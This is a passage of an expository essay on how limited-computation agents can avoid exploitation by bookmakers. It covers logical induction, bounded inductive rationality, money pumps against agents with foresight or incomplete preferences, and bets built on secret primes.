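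Like k-local coherence, this kind of standard tolerates any inconsistency that takes more work to find than the limit allows. It also barely constrains the agent's credences about the remote digit. If the agent can't calculate the digit, it could give credence 0.9 to its being 7 and split the other 0.1 among the remaining digits without making any mistake it could detect. Yet 0.9 seems unreasonable, because 7 makes up about a tenth of the digits that people have calculated.

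*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) raises the same problem for Hacking and others who relax the laws of probability until the agent has proved the relevant connection. The agent still needs some way to choose its credences before then.

### Betting against a population of programs

Garrabrant and his co-authors, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagine a vast population of computer programs that bet against the agent. The agent meets their standard if none of these programs can make unlimited money from it at limited risk.

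Each day, a program called a deductive process adds to a published list of proven statements. For example, its list on day n might contain every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The agent also posts a daily price between 0 and 1 for every statement in some formal language. This is the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true, so it is the agent's credence in the statement. The agent has to buy and sell shares at its posted prices with anyone who wants to trade.

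The programs, called traders, play the part of the bookmaker. Each day, a trader produces a formula for how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, based on the agent's prices up to and including that day's. One simple trader compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, "it is not the case that it is not the case that...". If the prices are 0.50 and 0.56, it buys 0.06 shares of the cheaper one and sells 0.06 shares of the more expensive one.

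Traders must be efficient, meaning that the time a trader takes to write its formula for day n can grow only polynomially with n. The formula must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices never causes a jump in the size of a trade.

### What counts as exploitation

A trader's shares are hard to value when nobody has yet proved or refuted the statements, so Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares in every plausible world. A plausible world marks each statement true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the deductive process has published so far. A trader exploits the agent if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

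Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share every day. The deductive process publishes the theorem on day 100. On day 99, the trader has lost 49.50 in the plausible worlds where the statement is false. From day 100 on, every share is worth 1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader is 50 ahead on day 100 and gains another 0.50 each day after. Its possible loss never exceeds 49.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the agent.

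A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten shares of B at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least 10.

An agent meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, contrast this with de Finetti's standard, under which a bookmaker can exploit the agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. They add that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A different limit on the traders would give a stronger or weaker criterion.

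The main theorem of "Logical Induction" is that for any deductive process, some computable sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion. So a machine that isn't logically omniscient and must trade with everyone at its posted prices can still avoid losing unlimited money to any efficient trader with a limited budget.

The criterion implies several kinds of good reasoning, because a trader could make money if any of them were missing. If the price of a statement kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, for example, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 0.20 per cycle. So every price must eventually settle. The settled prices must also be coherent, since a trader could otherwise repeat the same Dutch book every day.

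The criterion also constrains the agent's prices long before any proof arrives. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, and the program takes longer to run on larger inputs. For each input n, running the program would prove the statement "the output is 0, 1 or 2", but this may take far more than n days. If the agent kept pricing these statements below 0.95 on day n, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 0.05. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price the statement for input n close to 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas, which often came without proofs, after checking enough of them.

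### How to construct the prices

The proof of the main theorem describes a program that computes suitable prices. The program first makes a numbered list of all efficient traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit and stopping any program that exceeds its limit.

The program then gives the traders budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy of the trader that can lose at most b. Whenever the copy's next trade could push its losses beyond b in some plausible world, the program scales the trade down. It combines the copies into a single firm, where the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 1/2^(k+b) and trader k joins on day k. Without budgets, one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited winnings in the firm's total. The firm can never lose more than 2, which is the sum of each budget times its weight.

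Finally, the program looks for prices at which the firm can't make money. Any set of prices can be adjusted by raising each statement's price by the number of shares the firm wants to buy, or lowering it by the number it wants to sell, stopping at 1 or 0. Since the firm's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares priced at 1 and sells only shares priced at 0, so none of its trades can be profitable in any world.

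A self-referential statement shows why a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price. Let S be the statement "today's price of S is below 0.50". If the price is below 0.50, S is true and a trader should buy it; otherwise, S is false and the trader should sell it. If the trader switched abruptly from buying one share to selling one, no price would stop it from trading. But suppose it buys 10 × (0.50 − price) shares, where a negative number means a sale. It then trades nothing at exactly 0.50, so the program can post that price.

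A computer can find these prices only approximately, so the program allows the firm to gain up to 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on, which keeps its total gain from ever exceeding 1. If any trader could exploit the agent, that trader's copy with a large enough budget would make unlimited gains. The other copies can lose at most 2 in total, so the firm would make unlimited gains too, which is impossible.

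### Digits too expensive to compute

A logical inductor can put a price on a bet like Savage's, about a remote digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of statements of the form "this decimal digit of pi is a 7". The digits' positions come from the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the fourth position is already a number far too long to write out. If no trader can efficiently pick out a group of these digits in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten, a logical inductor's price for the nth statement on day n approaches 0.10.

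To see why, suppose the agent's price stays at 0.15. A trader with a budget of 1 sells a fifth of a share for each unit of its current wealth. It receives 0.03 per unit and pays out 0.20 if the digit is a 7, so its wealth falls by 17 per cent if the digit is a 7 and grows by 3 per cent otherwise. It waits for the deductive process to settle each bet before making another. After 1,000 settled bets, of which 100 were on 7s, its wealth would be nearly 2,900 times its original budget. It can never lose more than that budget, because each loss takes only part of what it has left.

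This trader has no Dutch book. It could lose on any one bet, and it never learns how to calculate the digits. It wins because the agent's price doesn't match how often 7 turns up. De Finetti's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.10 to 0.15 as a price for a digit that nobody can calculate. The logical induction criterion does give a reason, because an agent that meets it is also protected against traders who risk a limited amount and profit in the long run.

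A logical inductor doesn't solve Savage's other problem, which was when to stop calculating. "Logical Induction" acknowledges that the inductor doesn't decide what to think about. The inductor prices everything, whether or not anyone wants to bet on it.

### No guarantee by any date

Under the logical induction criterion, a finite series of trades does not count as exploitation, however much it earns, unless someone could continue it without limit. This applies to the trades of every real bookmaker, since each makes only finitely many.

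A related theorem is that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. It could therefore price every statement at random for the first million years, and anyone could Dutch-book it during that time.

For the program described above, the construction does limit each trader's winnings. The firm can't gain more than 1, and its other copies can't lose more than 2, so the weighted gain of any one copy is at most 3. The copy of trader k with budget b can therefore gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b). For the thousandth trader with a budget of 1, this is about 6 × 10^301. The actual maximum may be far smaller, but this argument doesn't prove that.

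There is also no computable limit on how long the prices take to settle. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement, a day after which the statement's price would stay within 0.1 of its final value. Provable statements end at 1 and refutable ones at 0, so anyone could tell the two apart by checking the price after that day. Logicians have proved that no program can make this distinction for every provable or refutable statement of arithmetic.

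The program is also extremely slow because it finds its prices by brute force. With 100 statements priced to the nearest 0.01, there are about 3 × 10^200 combinations to consider. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that logical induction puts no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation such a reasoner will need for a given task.

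A faster algorithm might exist, but no logical inductor can be as fast as the traders it resists. If the agent could compute all its prices in polynomial time, a trader could run the same calculation and learn today's price of S, the self-referential statement, before placing an order. It would buy one share if the price was below 0.50 and sell one otherwise. The order would be a fixed number by the time the trader submitted it, so it wouldn't break the continuity rule. The trader would gain at least 0.50 on each bet, and it would limit its risk by waiting for each bet to settle before making the next.

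The protection therefore depends on the bookmaker's computing power, much as efficiency in Yudkowsky's sense is relative to an observer. Even against weaker bookmakers, the theorem does not establish how much the agent would lose before the protection takes effect.

### Arbitrary answers to hard questions

One might object that a ban on efficient exploitation is too permissive, because it lets an agent believe almost anything about questions that are hard enough. The objection clearly succeeds against a simpler standard that only requires an agent to avoid Dutch books a bookmaker could find in polynomial time. Suppose an agent gives 0.991 to some remote digit being 7 and 0.001 to each of the other nine possibilities. These credences add up to 1, and a bookmaker who can't calculate the digit can't find a set of bets that is sure to win. The agent therefore meets the standard, and it would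 also have met it by giving 0.991 to 3 instead of 7.

Logical induction avoids this result for long series of similar questions, as in the example of the trader who sold bets on 7. But that trader needed many bets that the deductive process would settle, and a single question doesn't provide them. For example, nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and a logical inductor could price it at 0.02 or 0.98 tomorrow. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its final price is strictly between 0 and 1, which still allows a wide range of prices.

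Even a long series of questions can provide too little feedback. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group is tied to one remote digit of pi, and its statements are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. An agent that can't predict the digits ought to give each statement a probability of 0.50. If the digit for a group of a billion statements turns out to be even, the agent's record will look terrible, because it will have given 0.50 to a billion truths. But the billion statements amount to only one coin toss, so the record is little evidence of whether 0.50 was the right probability. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that an inductor's probabilities on series like this may be "pure guesswork".

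Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, think no theory of rationality could tell people in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. In their view, the most a theory can require is that an agent faced with many decisions learns to make them well.

I find this convincing as a reply about rationality, but less reassuring about exploitation. A bookmaker who doesn't know the answer can't guarantee a profit from an arbitrary price, but one who does can make a large profit from a single bet, before the agent can learn.

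### Judging choices instead of credences

Credences matter to a bookmaker only because they lead to trades, so a theory could also set standards for an agent's choices directly. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a series of decisions. In each round, it picks one of several options, estimates that option's reward, and then receives the actual reward, which is between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

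The agent learns from a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a certain reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good evidence against it. This means that the agent must follow the hypothesis's recommendations in infinitely many rounds, and the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in those rounds must grow without limit.

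The paper illustrates this with binary digits of pi. In each round, the agent can take a known amount x, which varies by round, or a gamble that pays the value of some remote digit, 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. That promise is always kept, so the agent can't build up evidence against the hypothesis, and from some round onwards its own estimate must be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the gamble and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the gamble pays 0.50 on average, so this promise is also kept in the long run. The same is true of promises of 0.499 and 0.4999. The agent's estimate therefore has to approach at least 0.50 or x, whichever is higher. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, it has to earn that much, which it can do only by gambling when x is below 0.50 and taking x when it is above, in all but a share of rounds that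 shrinks towards zero.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that runs an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the agent's option, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that repeatedly promises too much loses money until it can no longer outbid the others. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so none is shut out forever. In their example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n.

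The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate. No hypothesis ever goes into debt, so in total the winning bids can't exceed the rewards by more than the total allowance. After a million rounds, that allowance is about 24, so the agent overestimates by at most 0.000024 per round on average. But hypotheses far down the list can take a very long time to win an auction. If rivals keep bidding 0.50, the thousandth hypothesis will need more than 10^217,000 rounds to save enough from its allowance to win its first. A different schedule of allowances could help that hypothesis, but it would put others at a disadvantage.

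As with logical induction, the agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses it learns from. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, it could always recommend some other option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow the recommendation and so would never collect evidence against the hypothesis. But the agent can take only slightly longer than the time limit on its hypotheses, by a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly.

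"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" proves a result that applies directly to Dutch books. If one option in each round guarantees a certain reward, and the agent can identify that option efficiently, then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average guaranteed reward. Suppose the agent can always decline a bookmaker's offer and keep what it has, for a reward of 0.50. The hypothesis "decline, and expect 0.50" is correct in every round, so the agent will eventually earn at least 0.50 per round on average.

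However, an agent's average loss can shrink towards zero while its total loss grows without limit. Suppose the agent declines in most rounds but accepts a ruinous offer, with a reward of 0, in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After a million rounds it has lost 500, an average of only 0.0005 per round. The general criterion allows this, even though the bookmaker's profit has no limit. The auction's allowances would permit much smaller losses, but they too grow without limit. Logical induction is stricter, because it doesn't allow any efficient trader to make unlimited gains at limited risk.

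The theory of choice has an advantage when a bookmaker can predict the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent choosing between a certain 0.50 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.50 and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance. If it knew it would take the 0.50, the other option would be worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it knew it would take the other option, that option would be worth nothing, so it should take the 0.50. No deterministic agent can both know its own choice and choose the best option, so logical omniscience is impossible here even with unlimited computing power. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.50 in almost every round, because the promise of 0.50 always holds and the other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

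These agents don't have to be coherent in the way logical inductors eventually are. The authors leave open whether they could strengthen the criterion to require this. They also assume that the agent wants the highest reward in the current round, regardless of how its choice affects later ones. Their guarantee against losing money therefore doesn't cover an agent that accepts a profitable trade today but, several trades later, is worse off than when it started.

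## Long sequences of trades, memory and planning ahead

An agent that judges each trade separately can lose money over a long sequence of trades. But if someone can write down all the agent's exchange rates, a computer can quickly find a losing cycle, however long it is, so the length of the sequence isn't what makes the loss hard to foresee.

Suppose an agent will give 2 oranges for an apple, 3 pears for an orange, and 0.17 apples for a pear. A bookmaker who starts with 1 apple gets 2 oranges, then 6 pears, then 1.02 apples, a gain of 2 per cent per round. After 100 rounds, the bookmaker has about seven times as many apples as at the start, if the agent keeps the same rates and doesn't run out of fruit.

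### Finding a losing cycle

With 1,000 goods, about 4 × 10^2564 different cycles pass through every good exactly once, but nobody has to check them one by one. A cycle makes a profit if its rates multiply to more than 1, which means their logarithms add to more than 0. We can draw each good as a point and each rate as an arrow whose length is minus the logarithm of the rate. A profitable cycle is then a round trip with a negative total length.

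The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, detects such trips. It finds the shortest route to each good using at most one trade, then at most two, and so on. A route through 1,000 goods that never visits a good twice has at most 999 trades. If allowing a thousandth trade still makes some route shorter, that route must visit a good twice, and the loop between the two visits is profitable. The search takes about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

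An agent can run this check on its own rates before it starts trading. A margin also protects it here, as it does against Dutch books. Charging 1 per cent on each trade turns the bookmaker's 1.02 apples into about 0.99. If a cycle of 1,000 trades also gained 2 per cent in total, a margin of 0.002 per cent on each trade would remove the profit.

The search is fast only because the list of goods is short enough to write out. An agent that trades in combinations of 100 items could hold any of about 10^30 combinations, and no computer can store a network that large. Even a cycle of three trades could be hard to find among so many combinations.

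### Valuing everything on one scale

An agent can also prevent losing cycles without searching for them or remembering its past trades. It gives a fixed value to everything it might hold, and accepts a trade only if what it receives is worth at least as much as what it gives up. Suppose it values an apple at 6, an orange at 3 and a pear at 1. It will still give 2 oranges for an apple and 3 pears for an orange, but it will refuse to give 0.17 apples for a pear, because they are worth 1.02. The total value of its holdings never falls, so no sequence of trades can leave it with what it started with minus something it values.

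If the value of one item depends on another, as with a left and a right shoe, the scale has to cover whole holdings. Like coherent credences, the values can be badly wrong. An agent that values a yacht at 1 and a pencil at 2 will give up the yacht for the pencil, but nobody can get it to trade in a cycle.

The values have to stay fixed. A machine that re-estimated them with a new random simulation each time would have the same problem as one that drew new worlds for every question, and might sell a holding for 100 and buy it back for 103. If an agent revises the values because it has learned something new, the guarantee covers only the trades between revisions.

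### Planning backwards

No such scale can fit the preferences of an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the basic money pump, this agent starts with A, trades it to a bookmaker for C, trades C for B, and then gives up B and a penny to get A back.

An agent that knows all the offers in advance can use backward induction, which means predicting its last choice first and working back to the present. Gustafsson (2022) shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* how this blocks the scheme. The agent foresees that it would accept the third offer, so the second offer is in effect a choice between C and "A less a penny". The agent prefers C, so it accepts the first offer, refuses the second and ends up with C, having paid nothing.

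Philosophers have since designed money pumps that work against agents with foresight. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, note a weakness in the original one, which assumes that the agent would still trust its own future rationality after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson's book gives a version without this assumption. The agent has A, and the bookmaker makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

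1. Pay a penny and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The agent would accept the third offer because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and "A less a penny", so the agent pays the penny. If it had refused all three offers, it would have kept A for free. An agent with no foresight does better in this case. It refuses the first two offers because it prefers A to what they would leave it with, then accepts C without paying.

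Gustafsson extends this scheme to preference cycles of any length, and adds more offers to make the agent pay over $1,000,000. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) describes another pump, which he credits to Tom Dougherty, where planning makes no difference. An agent has an apple pie, a blueberry pie and a cherry pie, and prefers apple to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. For 10 cents each, it can swap a cherry pie for a blueberry pie, a blueberry pie for an apple pie, and an apple pie for a cherry pie. Each deal is available whatever the agent does about the others, and each improves its collection according to its preferences. It accepts all three and ends up with the same pies and 30 cents less.

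An agent using backward induction needs no memory of past trades, but it has to know the later offers and work through them. If each offer depends only on what the agent holds and how many offers are left, 50 offers and 1,000 possible holdings require a table of 50,000 entries. If each offer depends on all the agent's earlier answers, 50 offers have about 10^15 possible sequences of answers.

### Sticking to a plan

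A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and follows it even if it later prefers to do something else. It could plan to refuse all three of Gustafsson's offers and so keep A. It has to remember the plan, which might be as short as "refuse everything from this bookmaker" or need a separate instruction for every possible turn of events.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to actions locally, not globally. Gustafsson goes further, arguing that when the third offer comes, the agent prefers C to A, so following the old plan would mean acting against its preference. If the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, he takes that as a sign that the original preferences were irrational.

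A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that these arguments ignore an obvious response. Someone with circular preferences about pizza toppings can see what the bookmaker is trying to do and refuse to trade. The post attributes this omission to Gustafsson's principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what the agent can still reach. The principle does allow the agent to remember that it once could have kept A for free, but treats that lost opportunity as a sunk cost, which should not affect the present choice.

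A bookmaker cares only whether the agent will keep to its plan. A machine's designers could make it do so whether or not philosophers consider this rational.

### Remembering what it turned down

Elliott Thornley has proposed a memory-based defence for agents with incomplete preferences, which have what he calls preferential gaps. For example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, but if they have a preferential gap, they may still have no preference.

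A bookmaker could try to exploit this gap. The agent has the egg and accepts the album in exchange, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It then pays a dollar to swap the album for the egg, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. Thornley's rule is that the agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it will refuse to pay a dollar to get it back. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences.

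To show that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows its future offers and that it can use backward induction. An agent that can always keep its current holding doesn't need foresight. If it follows the rule, its holding is never worse than anything it has turned down, so an offer it prefers to that holding can't be worse either. It does need to remember what it has turned down, but it can forget any option that is worse than another on the list. Each new offer requires one comparison with each remembered option.

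If the agent's memory is limited, a bookmaker can use a cycle of trades longer than the agent can remember. Suppose the agent remembers only its last three trades and accepts any trade that neither its preferences nor the rule forbids. Suppose also that it has gaps between the egg, the album, a violin, a clock and a medal, and that adding or subtracting a dollar doesn't close any of them.

| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Items it remembers giving up before the trade |
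|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg | Album | None |
| 2 | Album | Violin | Egg |
| 3 | Violin | Clock | Egg, album |
| 4 | Clock | Medal | Egg, album, violin |
| 5 | Medal and 1 dollar | Egg | Album, violin, clock |

By the fifth trade, the agent has forgotten that it once had the egg, so it pays a dollar to get the egg back. The bookmaker can then start again. An agent that remembers m trades can lose a dollar every m + 2 trades this way. If it remembers a million trades, the bookmaker needs a million and one other items that the agent can't compare, and makes a dollar only about once every million trades. The agent could also keep a running total of what it has paid each customer and stop trading at some limit.

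Separate records are probably a greater danger than a small memory. If many copies of a machine trade from the same account without sharing their records, a bookmaker can make each offer to a different copy, and none of them will know what the others have given up.

An agent can avoid relying on memory by filling the gaps in its preferences in advance. It can rank all its options in one order that agrees with the preferences it already has, and then choose by that ranking. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) cites a result by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that such a ranking exists as long as no cycle among the agent's preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference. If the options are listed explicitly, a computer can find a ranking quickly.

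### Whether all other agents are exploitable

Thornley's rule is part of his argument against a common claim in AI safety that, according to certain theorems, any agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that fit expected utility, but it isn't about losses. The Dutch book theorem is, but it constrains only credences. Wald's complete class theorem connects expected utility with dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

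Yudkowsky replied that money pumps justify these two assumptions. He argued that an agent with circular preferences will lose pennies, and that if an agent can't compare two goods, Yudkowsky could swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a pump. Thornley answered that an agent following his rule would refuse the last of these swaps. He added that the pump against circular preferences doesn't establish transitivity. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but can't compare A and C, violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

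Another participant in the discussion objected that Thornley had only replaced an assumption about preferences with assumptions about foresight and following a rule. The participant added that an agent with one preferential gap would behave almost exactly like an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed with both points, but noted that an agent can have many gaps and may then behave quite differently.

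Gustafsson does offer a money pump against incomplete preferences. He accepts that the simple scheme with the egg and the album is unreliable, because the agent might keep the album and leave the bookmaker with an egg it doesn't want. In terms of the same two items, his own scheme has up to four offers and stops as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay 1 dollar and keep the egg.
2. Pay 2 dollars and keep the egg.
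3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg and 1 dollar for the album.

Gustafsson assumes that the agent is cautious, meaning it avoids any choice that might leave it worse off than the alternative and can't leave it better off. At the fourth offer, it has no preference and might do either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with "the album less a dollar" and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the album, so it would accept. At the second offer, it has no preference between the album and "the egg less 2 dollars", so it might pay the 2 dollars. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it worse off and couldn't leave it better off, so it accepts and pays 1 dollar for an egg it could have kept for free.

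Thornley's rule blocks this scheme. An agent that has refused to pay 1 dollar for the egg won't later pay 2, and one that has refused the album won't later accept the album minus a dollar. The agent can therefore refuse every offer safely.

Gustafsson considers a similar defence, in which the agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He concedes that this would block the pump if rationality required it, but sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan when the agent has no preference either way.

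This reply is weak if the question is what machines will do. It implies only that a rational agent may abandon the rule. An agent that keeps the rule still avoids the loss and never acts against its preferences. Gustafsson also says his argument doesn't depend on such offers being likely. He is testing whether preferences are rational, not estimating what a bookmaker could earn.

John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that incomplete preferences lead agents to follow dominated strategies. Petersen disputes this, using a rule similar to Thornley's. His agent chooses a plan that is acceptable to it now and isn't strictly worse than any other such plan that was available earlier. He proves that the agent will never follow a dominated plan, even when chance affects the outcome, provided the agent uses backward induction and its preferences contain no cycles of the kind Bossert and Suzumura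 rule out.

One worry is that an agent following this rule will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling and compares the agent to a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was arbitrary. One comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this merely "frontloads all the trammelling", so that it happens at the start. Trammelling matters to researchers who hope to use preferential gaps to build machines that people can shut down, but a bookmaker can't pump the agent whether or not it happens.

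### Losing over time without a mistake

Hedden doubts that a loss over time shows anything wrong with an agent's preferences. He uses a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a Russian nobleman who will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20, the nobleman is a fervent leftist and can sign a contract to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. He knows that by 60 he will be a fervent rightist and will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he does both, the donations cancel out and the money is gone. At both ages, he would prefer making neither donation to making both, yet each donation seems right to him when he decides on it.

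According to Hedden, an agent's options at any moment are only the decisions it can make at that moment. A sequence of actions over 40 years isn't one of those options, so choosing it can't be irrational. He compares the young and the old nobleman to two people in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

This objection doesn't make the agent harder to exploit. If Hedden is right, a bookmaker could take the nobleman's money without the nobleman making an irrational decision. But Hedden adds that a rational agent will avoid such losses if it can bind its future self and knows that it can. A machine that can rewrite its own code might find it easier to bind its future self than a person would.

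### When planning is hard

Backward induction can take an enormous amount of computation when a problem involves chance and a short description covers a huge number of possible situations. For example, a contract might have a long row of switches. The agent sets the first, a coin toss sets the second, the agent sets the third, and so on. The agent wins a prize if the final settings satisfy a list of three-part "or" statements. In 1985 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether the agent has a strategy that wins more than half the time.

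PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, however long the calculation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. PSPACE includes all of NP and coNP, and most computer scientists believe it also includes harder problems.

Papadimitriou's problem is hard because it takes so much time to solve, though it needs little memory. With 40 choices and 40 coin tosses, the switches can end up in about 10^24 arrangements. A computer checking a trillion per second would need about 38,000 years, but it would only have to remember the current arrangement and a few running totals. A winning strategy can also be too long to write down, because it may need a different response to every sequence of coin tosses.

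An agent with a fixed scale can avoid money pumps without solving this problem, for example by refusing contracts that it can't evaluate. If it does trade in them, any fixed estimate of each contract's value will keep it out of losing cycles, but a poor estimate may lead it to pay far too much. A bookmaker may have to solve the same problem to be sure that the estimate is wrong.

### Measuring inconsistency in choices

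Economists have found a similar contrast in records of what people buy. Suppose bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and a shopper buys 1 loaf and 2 cheeses. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 2 loaves and 1 cheese. The shopper spends 5 each week, when the other basket would have cost only 4. These choices are inconsistent if the shopper's tastes stayed the same and more food is always better. A bookmaker who knew the choices in advance could buy each basket for 4 in the week it was cheap and sell it to the shopper for 5 in the other week.

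Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum (2011) use this profit to measure how inconsistent a shopper is. Their money pump index is the profit from a cycle divided by the amount the shopper spent on the purchases in it. In this example, the profit is 2 and the shopper spent 10, so the index is 0.20.

Checking whether a list of purchases contains any such cycle is easy, for the same reason that finding a losing cycle of exchange rates is easy. But a long list can contain exponentially many cycles, each with its own index. An economist who wants to know how inconsistent a shopper typically is would need the mean or median index over all of them, and Bart Smeulders and co-authors proved in 2013 that calculating either is NP-hard. They also showed that a computer can find the largest and smallest index in polynomial time, so a bookmaker can quickly find the cycle with the highest index.

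## Bets designed by someone who already knows the answer

A bookmaker with far less computing power than the agent can still win by choosing an answer first and building the problem around it. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 with pen and paper and get 39,888,977, but recovering the two primes from the product takes much longer. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) use this example in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* to show how quickly the gap between multiplying and factoring widens as the numbers grow. They say that someone with a pen and a few coin flips can produce a 1,000-digit number that no computer could factor in any plausible amount of time.

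### The secret primes

Suppose a bookmaker picks two random primes, each 1,500 binary digits long, and publishes their product, which has about 900 decimal digits. A laptop can do this in seconds. The bookmaker then offers bets on the binary digits of the smaller prime, leaving out the last digit and the first 99. The last is always 1 because large primes are odd, and the size of the product gives some information about the earliest digits. The agent can't factor the product and knows nothing about the other 1,400 digits, so it trades bets on each at 0.50.

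For each binary digit, the bookmaker sells the agent a bet on the wrong value. The agent pays 700 and gets nothing back. A number has only one set of prime factors, so none of these bets pays out in any logically possible world. The arbitrage profit is 0.50 per unit staked, more than twice the sure loss of the machine that relied on five million broken sensors.

The bookmaker doesn't have to search for this Dutch book, and it can prove it has one by publishing the two primes for anyone to multiply. It also risks little, because if the agent can factor the product, it will refuse the bets and the bookmaker will have wasted only a few seconds of computing.

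A logical inductor's guarantee covers only traders on a fixed list of programs. The inductor can run all of those programs itself, so nothing they compute is hidden from it. The guarantee doesn't cover this bookmaker, whose primes come from random numbers that nobody else has seen.

### Problems that are easy to set and hard to solve

The scheme needs a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. More exactly, if someone picks an input at random and reveals only the output, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large random primes is probably a one-way function, though nobody has proved that any exist.

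A bookmaker needs cases that are typically hard and that come with their answers, but NP-hardness guarantees only that some cases are hard. Suppose the bookmaker tries to build a satisfiability puzzle by choosing a secret assignment and then writing random three-part "or" statements that the assignment makes true. For any three basic claims, there are eight ways to negate some or none of them, and the secret assignment rules out the one that makes all three parts false. Each claim appears in the form that the assignment makes true in four of the remaining seven, and in the false form in three. If a claim appears in 1,000 statements, its true form will turn up about 571 times. The agent can therefore recover most of the secret assignment by counting which form of each claim appears more often, even though satisfiability is NP-hard.

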